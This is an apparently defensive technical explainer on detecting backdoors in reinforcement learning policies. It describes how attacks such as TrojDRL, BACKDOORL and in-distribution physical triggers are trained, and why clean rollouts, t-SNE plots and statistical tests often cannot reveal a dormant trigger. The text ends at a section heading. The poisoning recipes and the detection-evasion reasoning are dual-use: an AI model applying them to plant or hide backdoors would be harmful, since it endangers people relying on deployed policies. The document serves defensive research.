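# Detecting backdoors and adversarial manipulation in reinforcement learning policies from states and neuron activations

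## What a backdoored policy is and what a defender can observe

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent takes actions in an environment, receives a numerical reward for the results, and adjusts itself to increase the reward. Training produces a policy, which is a function, usually a neural network, that maps what the agent observes to its next action. A backdoor is behaviour hidden in a policy that appears only when a trigger is present. The trigger can be a pattern, an event or a sequence of actions that an attacker chose in advance. Without the trigger, the policy performs about as well as one without a backdoor.

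The risk comes from how people obtain policies. Training is expensive, so users pay others to do it, download finished policies, or train in simulators that somebody else wrote. Nobody has yet documented such a backdoor in a deployed system. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), from a detection programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, states that hidden triggers are "not currently being seen in the wild".

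### States, rollouts and neurons in a lava-crossing task

MiniGrid is a Python library of small grid puzzles for reinforcement learning. In its Crossing task the agent starts in the top-left corner of a grid and has to reach a green square in the bottom-right. A line of orange "lava" squares runs across the grid with a single gap, and the line and the gap move from one attempt to the next. Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoors in DRL*, built their LavaWorld environment on this task. Their agent can step forward, rotate left or rotate right. Stepping into lava ends the attempt with nothing. Reaching the goal at step t earns

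R = 1 − 0.9 · t/T

where T is the largest number of steps allowed. With T = 250, the limit in these experiments, a policy that arrives at step 25 earns 0.91 and one that arrives at step 200 earns 0.28. One recorded run from start to end is a rollout.

The standard formal description of a reinforcement learning task is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of moving from state s to state s′ after action a, a reward function, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. In LavaWorld, the state is the layout of the lava together with the agent's position and direction. The agent observes only the 7×7 block of squares in front of it, encoded as three numbers per square, or 147 in all, so the process is partially observable. A log of states therefore differs from a log of observations. An attacker can tamper with the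 147 numbers without changing the grid, and a defender who logs only grid positions will see the resulting behaviour but not the tampering that caused it.

In one of the networks that Ashcraft and colleagues used, the 147 numbers pass through an embedding stage and then through two layers of 32 hidden neurons, which feed three outputs, one per action. Each hidden neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to get its activation. The activations change with every observation, even though the weights stay fixed after training. At each step of a rollout, a defender can record the state, observation, action and reward, and also the activations if the defender can inspect the inside of the network.

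Over many rollouts the states add up to a state distribution. For a policy π and a state s,

d_π(s) = E[steps spent in s during a rollout] / E[steps in a rollout]

where the averages run over random starting positions, chance events in the environment and any randomness in the policy. The values sum to one over all states, and a defender estimates them by counting. (Theoretical work often uses a discounted version, (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s), which gives early steps more weight.) A competent policy in LavaWorld passes through the gap in nearly every rollout and almost never stands on lava. If a trigger sends it into the lava, that share jumps. The distribution depends on the environment as much as on the policy, so two sets of rollouts are comparable only if they come from the same environment with the same random starts. And where positions are continuous, as for a robot, no state ever recurs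 exactly. Counting then requires bins or some estimate of density.

### How training binds a trigger to an action

A backdoored policy behaves like two policies, which *PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) represents as π_fail(s) when the trigger is present and π_win(s) otherwise. An attacker has to encode both behaviours in the same weights, because anyone who read the code would find an explicit branch between them.

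Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019), in *TrojDRL*, gave the first demonstration that this works for deep reinforcement learning, on six Atari games. Their trigger is a small patch in the upper left corner of the screen. In the notation of Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, the altered observation is

s̃ = (1 − m)∘s + m∘Δ

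Here s is the original observation as an array of numbers, m is a mask of zeros and ones of the same size, Δ holds the trigger pattern, and ∘ means multiplication entry by entry. The pattern replaces the original values wherever the mask is 1 and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, if a four-pixel observation is s = (5, 7, 2, 9), with m = (1, 0, 0, 0) and Δ = (3, 3, 3, 3), the policy receives (3, 7, 2, 9). Some papers, including *PolicyGuard*, swap the roles of m and 1 − m, but the operation is the same.

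A patch stamped on the screen has no effect until training links it to an action, and the attacker uses the rewards to make that link. TrojDRL attacks actor-critic training, in which one network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates how much reward to expect from a state. Training strengthens an action according to its advantage, which is how far the reward exceeds the critic's estimate. Giving a high reward in every stamped state would fail, because the critic's estimate would rise to match and no action would have a larger advantage than the others. Kiourti and colleagues therefore force the target action in half of the stamped states and give it a high reward, and force some other action in the other half and give it a low one. If these rewards are +1 and −1 and we ignore later rewards, the critic's estimate settles near 0, so the target action has an advantage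 of about +1 and the alternatives about −1. The actor then learns to choose the target action whenever the patch appears.

That version assumes a "strong" attacker, who runs the training and can overwrite the agent's actions. A "weak" attacker controls only the environment, and so stamps the state and sets the reward based on the action the agent picks. An untargeted version rewards random actions in stamped states to make the policy act erratically when triggered.

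The targeted attack needed only about 20,000 stamped states among 80 million, or 0.025%. In the game Breakout, Kiourti and colleagues showed the patch continuously and counted states until the policy lost a life. The backdoored policies lasted 20 to 26 states on average, compared with 723 for a normally trained policy. Without the patch, the backdoored policies averaged between 621 and 741 states and the normal one 613, with standard deviations in the hundreds. A defender therefore cannot detect the backdoor by measuring only how well the policy plays without the patch.

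The LavaWorld attack works the same way. Ashcraft and colleagues trained each agent in ten parallel copies of the environment, eight clean and two poisoned. In the poisoned copies, the observation contained the trigger, and the agent received a reward for entering lava but none for reaching the goal. The resulting policies reached the goal in 98% to 99% of clean rollouts and walked into the lava in 98% of triggered ones.

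Ashcraft and colleagues remarked that a changed reward function "seems to be mandatory" for such attacks, but later attacks work without one. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) presents Daze, a backdoor attack on the training supply chain that alters no rewards, and *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) describes an attack that edits the weights of a finished policy directly and needs no data. A defender who checks every reward in the training log and finds none altered can therefore rule out TrojDRL, but not other backdoors.

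### Opponents as triggers, and manipulation without a backdoor

TrojDRL requires an attacker who can modify the agent's observations. This is often unrealistic in a two-agent game, where each agent's observations depend on the physics of both bodies. *BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021) showed that the opponent's actions can serve as the trigger. In its experiments, simulated robots raced, blocked or wrestled each other, and the trigger was the opponent standing still for a short while.

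They built the backdoor by imitation. First they trained a policy to lose as quickly as possible, by reversing the reward and penalizing every step the game lasted. Then they recorded games in which a hard-coded victim played to win until it met the trigger and played to lose afterwards. Finally they trained a single network with memory to copy the victim's actions in those recordings. When the opponent showed the trigger, the victim's winning rate fell by 17% to 37% across the four games. Its losing rate rose by 4% to 33%, and ties account for the difference. This effect is much weaker than the collapse in Breakout, but the backdoor poses an extra problem for a defender because the policy's current observation may be entirely ordinary when it plays badly. The trigger lasts only a few steps, and the network's memory keeps it playing to lose after the trigger has gone.

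An attacker can make a policy fail without either kind of backdoor. One way is to compute small changes to the policy's input that lead it to a bad action; the changed inputs are called adversarial examples. Another is to hold the victim's policy fixed and train an opponent to beat it, as Adam Gleave and colleagues did in work that *BACKDOORL* adapts for its losing policy. Both attacks exploit weaknesses the policy already has, without tampering with its training.

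Reese and colleagues say that adversarial examples and backdoors are very similar in behaviour, and that confusion between them caused trouble throughout the TrojAI programme. Its evaluators tried to make their test models robust to adversarial examples so that detectors would not mistake a weakness to them for a backdoor. Reese and colleagues also report "natural" trojans, weaknesses that a model picks up by accident from shortcuts in its training data. The cause still matters for the remedy, because replacing a backdoored policy with one trained in a trusted setting removes the backdoor, but the new policy may be just as vulnerable to a well-trained opponent.

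### In-distribution triggers

Ashcraft and colleagues built four environments to compare triggers that belong to the environment with triggers that do not. They count a training run as successful if the triggered behaviour appears in at least 95% of triggered rollouts.

| Environment | Trigger | In-distribution? | Successful backdoor runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LavaWorld | All numbers in the observation shifted or multiplied | No | 242 of 450 |
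| Randomized LavaWorld | A small pattern of lava squares, such as a cross | Yes | 99 of 741 |
| Colorful Memory | Particular colours on 3, 9 or 12 wall squares | Yes | 242 of 360 |
| Modified Safety Gymnasium | Two moving blocks that hold fixed angles around a robot | Yes, with a reservation | 239 of 240 |

In plain LavaWorld, observations normally contain integers from 0 to 10. The trigger adds between 20 and 200 to each integer, or multiplies each by 10 to 24, and wraps the result at 256. No arrangement of lava could produce such numbers, so this is an out-of-distribution trigger. To use it, an attacker has to alter observations between the deployed system's sensor and its policy network, and few attackers have that access.

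An in-distribution trigger is something that can plausibly occur in the environment, though very rarely by chance. In Randomized LavaWorld, the trigger is a cross of five lava squares, which can occur because ten squares are placed at random, but rarely does. In Colorful Memory, the agent sees a key or a ball, walks down a corridor and has to pick the matching object at the end; the triggered agent picks the other one. In Modified Safety Gymnasium, a wheeled robot drives to a green circle and avoids a red one, but heads for the red one when two of the scene's moving blocks are beside the robot. Ashcraft and colleagues consider these backdoors the greater threat because an attacker can set them off without touching any software, for example by painting a wall or driving two carts alongside a robot.

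This convenience carries some risk of exposure for the attacker, which we can estimate for Colorful Memory. Each wall square takes one of six colours, so a trigger of three squares has 6³ = 216 possible patterns. If the colours are equally likely, a defender who runs 1,000 clean rollouts has a 99% chance of hitting the trigger at least once. But the defender would expect to see only four or five wrong choices, which are easy to mistake for ordinary errors. A nine-square trigger has about ten million patterns, and the chance that it appears at all in 1,000 rollouts is roughly 1 in 10,000. The Colorful Memory agents also often misbehaved when the walls merely resembled the trigger, and Ashcraft and colleagues had to add clean training environments with near-miss patterns to suppress this.

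Such backdoors were harder to train than clean policies in Randomized LavaWorld, where only 13% of the attempts succeeded while every clean run learned its task. But the Safety Gymnasium backdoor was trained successfully in almost every attempt, so the environment seems to matter at least as much as the kind of trigger.

The boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution triggers is not sharp. In Safety Gymnasium, a single sensor reading with two blocks in the trigger position can happen by chance, but a long run of such readings almost certainly cannot. Ashcraft and colleagues call the trigger in-distribution because their policy takes one reading at a time, and they leave the general case open. A monitor that examines sequences of states can therefore detect a trigger that looks normal when each state is examined separately. Vyas and colleagues use the term "in-distribution" more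 loosely. One of their triggers is a missing tile in the wall of Breakout, which looks like part of the game although the game's mechanics never produce it in practice.

To act in the physical world, an attacker needs a trigger that still works after passing through the robot's sensors. An in-distribution trigger is one way to achieve this, but it isn't strictly necessary. In *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) laid a printed patch on the laboratory floor in front of a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled research robot. The patch changes the camera image, but the attacker can't control the robot's laser range readings, which differ on every approach. A TrojDRL-style backdoor with a fixed pattern worked in only 34.5% of trials. Training with a family of varying patches raised this to 83.5%, while the robot still completed its ordinary task in 89.1% of trials,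 compared with 91.1% for a clean policy.

### Is the policy backdoored, or is a trigger active now?

Papers use "backdoor detection" for two tasks. Screening means checking whether a trained policy contains a backdoor, ideally before deploying it. Most of the TrojAI programme was about screening. Detectors received a trained model, without its training data, and had to predict whether somebody had tampered with it. Monitoring means checking whether a trigger is currently active. The classifier of Vyas and colleagues, which flags unusual activations in a lava-crossing agent, is a monitor, and so is *PolicyGuard*.

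Screening a policy for a backdoor is a separate task from monitoring its rollouts for signs that the backdoor is firing. A monitor can correctly raise no alarm over a thousand clean rollouts even though the policy is backdoored. Correctly flagging a policy in screening, in turn, doesn't show when the backdoor will fire. Screening errors are counted per policy and monitoring errors per step or per rollout, so accuracy figures from the two are not comparable, even when both are reported as AUC.

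Guo and Huang stress that monitoring must also work while the policy is running. Some earlier defences need the complete rollout to identify suspicious steps, which is good enough for a later investigation but too late to stop the car. *PolicyGuard* has to decide at each step using only what has happened so far.

Methods also differ in the access they need. A defender with white-box access can read the policy's weights and activations, while one with black-box access can see only its inputs and outputs. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) needs no training data or clean data, only black-box queries and a simulator in which the defender can try out candidate input sequences. Activation clustering, by contrast, needs the training data because it groups training samples by the activations they produce. Kiourti and colleagues point out that a user who bought a finished policy will not have that data.

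| Approach | Question | Clean rollouts | Clean policy | Weights | Activations | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | Backdoored? | No | No | To compute activations | Yes | Yes |
| Weight statistics (Reese and colleagues) | Backdoored? | No | Works best with a set of reference models | Yes | No | No |
| Comparison with a trusted policy | Backdoored? | Yes | Yes, or rollouts recorded from one | No | Optional | No |
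| Search in a simulator (*Plan2Cleanse*) | Backdoored? (at test time) | No | No | No | No | No |
| Activation classifier (Vyas and colleagues) | Trigger active now? | Yes | No | To compute activations | Yes | No |
| Uncertainty over states and actions (Guo and Huang) | Trigger active now? | Yes | No | No | No | No |

Both monitors in the table need clean rollouts. The defender can collect these from the suspect policy itself by running it in a trusted environment, because the policy behaves normally while its backdoor is dormant. This method fails if the environment is not clean. *Plan2Cleanse* allows for that possibility, and a short in-distribution trigger like the three coloured squares could appear in the reference data by chance.

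A clean policy is harder to obtain because somebody has to train it for the same task in a trusted setting. The end user Vyas and colleagues consider lacks the resources to retrain even once. Anyone who does have a clean policy might reasonably use it instead of the suspect one. Clean policies are most useful to evaluators, who can train both clean and backdoored policies and compare them while the trigger is absent.

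## Comparing a suspect policy with a clean one when no trigger is present

*UNIDOOR* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares clean and backdoored policies with no trigger present. Its attack rewards a target action, as TrojDRL does, but keeps adjusting the reward during training so that the policy learns the backdoor without harming its ordinary performance.

Ma and colleagues compared clean and backdoored policies on six control tasks from Gym, a library of standard test environments. In one task, CartPole, a cart moves left and right to balance a pole. They ran the policies for 10,000 time steps with no trigger, plotted the states and found the distributions "nearly identical". They also plotted the neuron activations using t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional data onto a flat plot, and found those of the clean and backdoored policies "indistinguishable". Animations of the policies looked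 similar too. When the trigger was constantly present, the difference was obvious. The backdoored CartPole policy balanced the pole for 495 steps on average without the trigger, but only about 10 with it.

Ma and colleagues conclude that the backdoor is stealthy while inactive, but this conclusion is based on a person looking at plots and animations, with no test statistic. A numerical test might have found differences that visual inspection missed.

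### Collecting comparable rollouts

The evaluator has to keep the environment, its random starts, the step limit and the rule for choosing actions the same for both policies. The rule matters because many policies output action probabilities, and a policy that samples from them visits more varied states than it would if it always took the most likely action. The evaluator then draws a list of random seeds and runs both policies once on each seed, so that they face the same starting states. The log should record the rollout number with every state, because the tests need it.

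Comparing states first makes sense because it requires no access to the network's internals. To compare activations, the evaluator should feed both networks the same observations. If each network processed its own rollouts, a difference in activations might only reflect a difference in the states visited. Networks with memory must receive the observations as whole sequences in their original order.

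The same replay gives both policies' action probabilities on identical inputs. Ma and colleagues define the attacker's aim in these terms: the backdoored policy π† should stay as close as possible to the clean policy π in states without a trigger. One measure they name is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

D(π†‖π) = Σₐ π†(a|s) log [π†(a|s) / π(a|s)]

which is zero when both policies give every action a the same probability in state s. An evaluator who holds both policies can average this over the replayed states.

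### Tests on the recorded states

The simplest comparison uses histograms. For each variable, such as the cart's position, the evaluator divides the range into bins and compares the share of steps in each bin. The total variation distance turns the gap into one number:

d_TV(P, Q) = ½ Σₓ |P(x) − Q(x)|

The total variation distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (Li and Mossel, 2026) defines it equivalently as the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same set of outcomes. If one policy spends 50% of its steps left of centre and another spends 60%, the distance over two bins, left of centre and everywhere else, is 0.1.

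Histograms of single variables can miss differences in how variables combine. Suppose two CartPole policies each spend half their steps left of centre and half their steps with the pole leaning left. Under one policy the pole always leans towards the centre, and under the other it always leans away. Their left/right histograms match for both position and lean, but the two policies never share a combination of the two.

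The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test also takes one variable at a time but needs no bins. It uses the cumulative distribution F(z), the share of values at or below z, and measures the largest gap between the two samples:

Z = max_z |F_P(z) − F_Q(z)|

Testing more variables raises the chance of a false alarm. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) therefore applies the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With four variables and a level of 5%, a difference in any one variable counts as significant only if its test gives p < 0.0125. For categorical variables, such as the type of object on a MiniGrid square, a chi-squared test on the counts is more suitable.

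Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all variables together. It needs a kernel, a function k(x, y) that measures the similarity of two states. Rabanser and colleagues use exp(−‖x − y‖²/σ), with σ set to the median distance between points. Then

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 · average k(x, y)

where x and x′ are different states from one policy, and y and y′ are different states from the other. If each sample is a tight clump and the clumps lie far apart, this is about 1 + 1 − 0 = 2. If the clumps coincide, it is about 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) notes that with a suitable ("characteristic") kernel, the MMD is a true distance, so with unlimited data it is zero only for identical distributions. To get a p-value from finite samples, the evaluator pools them, reassigns the labels at random many times, and counts how often the shuffled MMD is at least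 as large as the real one.

Another approach is to train a classifier to tell the samples apart. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, label one sample 0 and the other 1, shuffle them, split them into a training and a test part, train the classifier on the first and measure its accuracy on the second. If the distributions are the same, the accuracy varies around 50% with variance 1/(4n), where n is the number of test samples. For n = 1,000, anything above about 52.6% is significant at the 5% level. If the classifier's true accuracy is ½ + ε, the chance of detecting the difference at significance level α is about

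Φ( (ε√n − Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/2) / √(¼ − ε²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A classifier with a true accuracy of 55% would thus detect the difference 26% of the time with 100 test samples and 94% of the time with 1,000. The method also shows where the policies differ, because the evaluator can replay the states that the classifier labelled correctly with the most confidence.

Rabanser and colleagues compared these tests on two image datasets, which they changed by adding noise, rotating images, removing classes and in other ways. The table shows the share of changes that each test detected.

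| Test | 100 samples | 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov on raw pixels | 36% | 54% |
| MMD on raw pixels | 28% | 55% |
| Classifier trained to separate the samples | 21% | 51% |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov on the outputs of an existing image classifier | 47% | 70% |

The simple tests did about as well as MMD, and the classifier needed more data. Testing the outputs of a network already trained on the task worked best. For a policy, the nearest equivalent would be testing its action probabilities, but these results come from images, and the ranking may not hold for rollouts.

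### Why the rollout is the independent unit

In their standard form, these tests assume independent samples, but the steps of a rollout are not independent. A cart that is left of centre now will almost certainly be left of centre at the next step. In *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg and Mannor (2020) analysed 10,000 rollouts of 1,000 steps from a trained agent in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and found that its rewards stayed correlated for hundreds of steps. Separate rollouts are independent as long as each one starts afresh.

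Time steps from the same rollout can be correlated, so 10,000 of them may provide less evidence than 10,000 independent steps would. They make up only about 20 rollouts of CartPole, at 495 steps each, and about 79 of MountainCar, where a car has to rock its way up a hill and the backdoored policies took 127 steps on average. If the correlation between two steps of a 500-step rollout averages 0.1, then 20 such rollouts estimate the mean of a variable only as precisely as 196 independent steps would.

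Ignoring the correlation produces false alarms. Chwialkowski, Sejdinovic and Gretton (2014), in *A Wild Bootstrap for Degenerate Kernel Tests*, drew two samples of 500 points from the same distribution, generating each point from the one before. An MMD test with ordinary shuffling, set to a false positive rate of 5%, gave a false positive 68% of the time. Biologists call this mistake pseudoreplication. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* gives the example of two rats with ten measurements each. Testing whether their population mean is 50 yields p = 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ if the sample size is taken as twenty measurements and p = 0.287 if it is taken as two rats.

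The simplest remedy is to shuffle whole rollouts instead of steps. If both policies ran on the same seeds, the evaluator randomly swaps the two rollouts of each seed, which gives about a million arrangements for 20 seeds. For the classifier test, both rollouts of a seed must go entirely into either the training set or the test set. Otherwise the classifier can recognise a lava layout from training and score above 50% even when the policies are identical. The p-value for its accuracy should also come from shuffling whole rollouts, since the variance formula assumes that steps are independent.

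Chwialkowski and colleagues propose a remedy that still uses individual steps. Their "wild bootstrap" multiplies the terms of the MMD by random numbers that are correlated over time, to imitate the dependence in the data. In the experiment above, it cut false alarms from 68% to between 6% and 11%, depending on the version. But it assumes a stationary process, one whose statistics don't change over time. In HalfCheetah, the variance of the rewards kept changing throughout the rollout, so shuffling whole rollouts is safer.

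A test can treat each rollout as one unit and still use the rewards from its individual steps. Greenberg and Mannor weight the steps of a rollout by the inverse of their covariance matrix, which makes better use of the data than a plain average. They set the alarm threshold by resampling whole rollouts from a reference set. In HalfCheetah, 300 reference rollouts were enough for reasonable results.

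A test that counts each rollout as a sample can show whether two particular policies behave differently, but not whether a backdoor is the reason. Two clean policies with different random initial weights also behave differently, and with enough rollouts any such difference becomes statistically significant. Rabanser and colleagues found a significant but harmless difference even between the official training and test images of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, where the sixes in one part leaned slightly to the right. *Experimental Designs for Preclinical Neuroscience Experiments* defines the experimental unit as the smallest entity that can independently receive a treatment. Here the treatment is poisoning, which the attacker applies to a training run, so the unit for testing whether a backdoor is the cause is the trained policy.

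An evaluator therefore needs several clean policies, to see whether the suspect differs from them by more than they differ from each other. Having few policies severely limits this comparison. There are only 20 ways to divide six policies into two groups of three, so a test that shuffles the labels of three clean and three backdoored policies can't give a p-value below 0.05. Ma and colleagues averaged their results over three random seeds.

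### Comparing the neurons of two networks

One could apply the same tests to activations, one neuron at a time. This works only if neuron 7 in one network has the same role as neuron 7 in the other, which is generally not true of two separately trained networks. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's function unchanged. The hidden layers that Ma and colleagues used for the Gym tasks have 64 neurons, which allows 64! ≈ 10⁸⁹ orderings per layer. Their neurons also use the tanh function, and because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), flipping the sign of all weights into and out of a neuron also leaves the function unchanged. Training from a random start can end in any of these arrangements. Even the best matching between neurons may be poor, because one network can use several neurons to compute what another computes in one.

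Similarity measures avoid the problem by comparing how each network relates the inputs to each other. Suppose a layer with two neurons has the activations (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) on three inputs. The inner products between these rows form the matrix

K = [1 0 1; 0 1 1; 1 1 2]

Swapping the two neurons gives the rows (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and K stays the same. If L is the corresponding matrix for the second network on the same n inputs, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures how well they agree:

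HSIC(K, L) = Tr(KHLH)/n²

Here H subtracts the averages, and Tr sums the diagonal. Chwialkowski and colleagues use HSIC to test whether two variables are independent. To compare networks, researchers usually divide it by √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L)), which gives a value between 0 and 1 called centred kernel alignment. With inner products as the kernel, reordering the neurons, flipping their signs or rotating the activations does not change this value.

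Low alignment between a suspect network and a clean one is suspicious only if clean networks align better with each other. High alignment is only weak evidence that the suspect network is clean, because the score averages over all inputs and the activations may still differ greatly on a few.

The neurons of a suspect policy and a clean one are easier to match when the attacker modifies a finished policy, because the altered network starts from the original's weights and probably keeps most of its neuron order. A defender who still has the original can then compare the two neuron by neuron. Ma and colleagues also tested this kind of attack, in which the attacker downloads a published policy, inserts a backdoor and uploads the altered version. In six Gym tasks with one backdoor each, the trigger produced the target action 74.5% of the time on average, while ordinary performance stayed at 0.987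 on a scale where 1 is the upper reference score.

### t-SNE and its weaknesses as evidence

t-SNE starts from the distances between data points, so the order of the neurons doesn't affect a map of a single network. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, describe how it works. For each point xᵢ, t-SNE converts distances into the probability that xⱼ is its neighbour:

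p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/2σᵢ²) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖²/2σᵢ²)

The algorithm chooses a width σᵢ for each point so that all points have roughly the same effective number of neighbours, a setting called the perplexity. Averaging p(j|i) and p(i|j) and dividing by the number of points gives a value pᵢⱼ for each pair. On the flat map, where points have positions yᵢ, the corresponding qᵢⱼ is proportional to 1/(1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²). The algorithm then moves the points on the map step by step to reduce the Kullback-Leibler divergence Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ/qᵢⱼ).

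Very different datasets can produce the same t-SNE map. If we add a constant C to every squared distance, each term in the formula for p(j|i) gains the factor exp(−C/2σᵢ²), which cancels. Suppose two clusters have squared distances of 1 within a cluster and 9 between clusters, and we add 1,000 to each. The distances become 31.64 and 31.76, so all points are almost equally far apart, but t-SNE draws the same two clusters. Bergam and colleagues built a dataset like this to match one of 2,638 cells, and its map was practically the same as the original's. They also found that changing the squared distances among 200 equidistant points by about 1% gave strikingly different maps.

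How t-SNE treats outliers matters more for backdoors, because a few triggered steps among thousands of normal ones might appear as outliers. Bergam and colleagues plotted 5,050 users of a financial service, 50 of whom were committing fraud. t-SNE mixed the fraudulent users in with the others. Principal component analysis, a simpler method that projects the data onto the directions of greatest variation, kept most of them separate. Bergam and colleagues also proved that a finished t-SNE map cannot place a point farther from the rest than about 3.3 times the width of the rest, however extreme the point is in the data.

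Li and Mossel proved that for points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, the optimal t-SNE map squeezes nearly all of them into a tiny ball. This is less of a problem in practice because the result concerns the limit of very many dimensions, and the algorithm usually stops at a good but suboptimal map, which may be more informative than the optimal one.

t-SNE does have a proven strength, which is that sufficiently well-separated clusters in the data also appear as clusters on the map. A plot that mixes clean and backdoored activations is therefore some evidence against a large, clear-cut difference. But when the two networks were trained separately, the order of their neurons alone may split a joint map into two clusters. Drawing one map per network avoids this, and then the evaluator has to judge by eye whether two pictures look alike. The plots in *UNIDOOR* are consistent with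 identical activations, and also with differences that t-SNE cannot show.

### Why a rare trigger leaves the rollouts almost unchanged

Better tests would fix many of these problems, but even a perfect test may have almost nothing to detect. When only 10% of the images were altered, Rabanser and colleagues' best Kolmogorov-Smirnov method detected the change 25% of the time with 100 samples and 66% of the time with 10,000. A dormant backdoor can affect far fewer than 10% of states.

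Suppose that a clean and a backdoored policy act identically except in a set of states B, the states that contain the trigger. Let p be the chance that a rollout reaches B. Now run both policies from the same starting state, with the same random numbers for the environment and for the choice of actions. Outside B they take the same actions and so move to the same next states. The two rollouts are therefore identical unless they reach B, which happens with probability p. It follows that for any event E that a rollout can show,

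|P_clean(E) − P_backdoored(E)| ≤ p

In other words, the total variation distance between the two distributions of rollouts is at most p. For N independent rollouts, the chance that any of them reaches B is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, which is at most Np. A detector is just a rule that raises an alarm on some sets of rollouts, so

true positive rate ≤ false positive rate + Np

This holds for every test on states and actions, including having a person watch animations. For a policy with memory, the argument works if "state" includes everything the policy has observed so far.

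For the nine-square trigger in Colorful Memory, Np is about 0.0001 over 1,000 clean rollouts, so at a false positive rate of 5% no detector of this kind can have a true positive rate above 5.01%. For the out-of-distribution trigger in plain LavaWorld, p is zero, so clean rollouts contain no information about the backdoor.

Real backdoors only approximate this ideal, because poisoned training also shifts behaviour in ordinary states. If the two policies' action probabilities differ by up to ε (in total variation) in every state outside B, the bound for a rollout of T steps grows to p + Tε. With ε = 0.0001 and T = 500, Tε is 0.05, and many rollouts might reveal such a difference. Ma and colleagues report ordinary performance of 0.99 or more in four of the six Gym tasks but only 0.88 in Bipedal Walker, and the paper on the BehaviorGuard detector reports that backdoored policies drift even without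 a trigger. A test can detect these side effects, but it must still distinguish them from normal variation among clean policies.

The bound also doesn't apply to activations. Two networks can choose the same action through different internal computations, so a backdoor might leave traces in the activations even on ordinary inputs. White-box access is therefore valuable, although the evaluator again needs to know how much activations vary among clean networks.

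### What a clean record rules out

Suppose a trigger arises by chance once in a million steps. The chance that it appears at least once in 10,000 steps, the length of the comparison in *UNIDOOR*, is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰’⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00995

or about 1%. The formula treats steps as independent, but correlation cannot push the chance above 1%, because the expected number of appearances is only 0.01. For an even chance of seeing the trigger, the evaluator would need about 693,000 independent steps, and for a 95% chance about 3 million.

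The same calculation in reverse gives the "rule of three". If an event never happens in n independent trials, then with 95% confidence its probability is below about 3/n. This comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 2.996/n for large n. After 1,000 rollouts without misbehaviour, the upper limit on the misbehaviour rate under the same conditions is about 0.3% of rollouts. For the 20 or so CartPole rollouts in 10,000 steps, the limit is about 14%. Steps within a rollout are correlated, so treating all 10,000 as independent trials would wrongly lower the limit to 0.03%.

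The rule covers only misbehaviour that the evaluator would recognise, under the starting conditions of the test. It also limits only how often the trigger appears by accident. If an attacker can place the trigger on purpose, even 3 million clean rollouts put no limit on how often the backdoor will fire once the policy is in use.

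## Screening training data and policies before deployment

Clean rollouts reveal little about a dormant backdoor, so most screening methods use other evidence. A defender who has the training data can search it for poisoned samples. One who has a large collection of clean and backdoored example policies can train a classifier to tell them apart. One who has only the suspect policy and a simulator can still search for inputs that make the policy fail.

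### Activation clustering and spectral signatures

Bryant Chen and colleagues developed activation clustering, and Tran, Li and Madry developed spectral signatures, to find poisoned samples in the training data of image classifiers. In a typical attack on a classifier, the attacker stamps a pattern on some pictures of stop signs and labels them "speed limit". The network learns to recognise real speed limit signs by their digits and the stamped stop signs by the pattern, so the two groups should produce different activations in the last hidden layer even though they get the same label.

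Activation clustering looks for this difference as follows:

1. Run all training samples through the trained network and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
2. Group the samples by label.
3. Compress the activations of each group to a few dimensions, with principal component analysis or with independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions.
4. Split each group in two with k-means, an algorithm that places k centres (here k = 2), assigns each point to the nearest centre, and moves the centres until the assignments stop changing.
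5. Flag a cluster as poisoned if it is much smaller than the other, or if the two are unusually well separated.

The silhouette score is a common measure of cluster separation. For each point, it is (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is the average distance to the other points in the same cluster and b is the average distance to the points in the other cluster. A score near 1 means the clusters are far apart.

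Spectral signatures use the same activations but give each sample a score. For each label, the defender subtracts the mean μ from the activations hᵢ, finds the direction v in which they vary most, and computes

τᵢ = ((hᵢ − μ) · v)²

The defender then removes the samples with the highest scores and retrains the network on the rest.

This works only if the poisoned samples determine the direction v. Suppose they make up a share ε of the group and lie at a distance D from the clean samples. They add ε(1 − ε)D² to the variance along the line between the poisoned and clean samples. If the clean samples have a variance of 1 along that line and 2 in some other direction, v points towards the poisoned samples only if ε(1 − ε)D² is greater than 1. If 10% of the samples are poisoned, D has to exceed 3.3 standard deviations of the clean samples along that line. If 0.025% are poisoned, as in *TrojDRL*,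 D has to exceed 63 standard deviations.

### Why these methods fit policies badly

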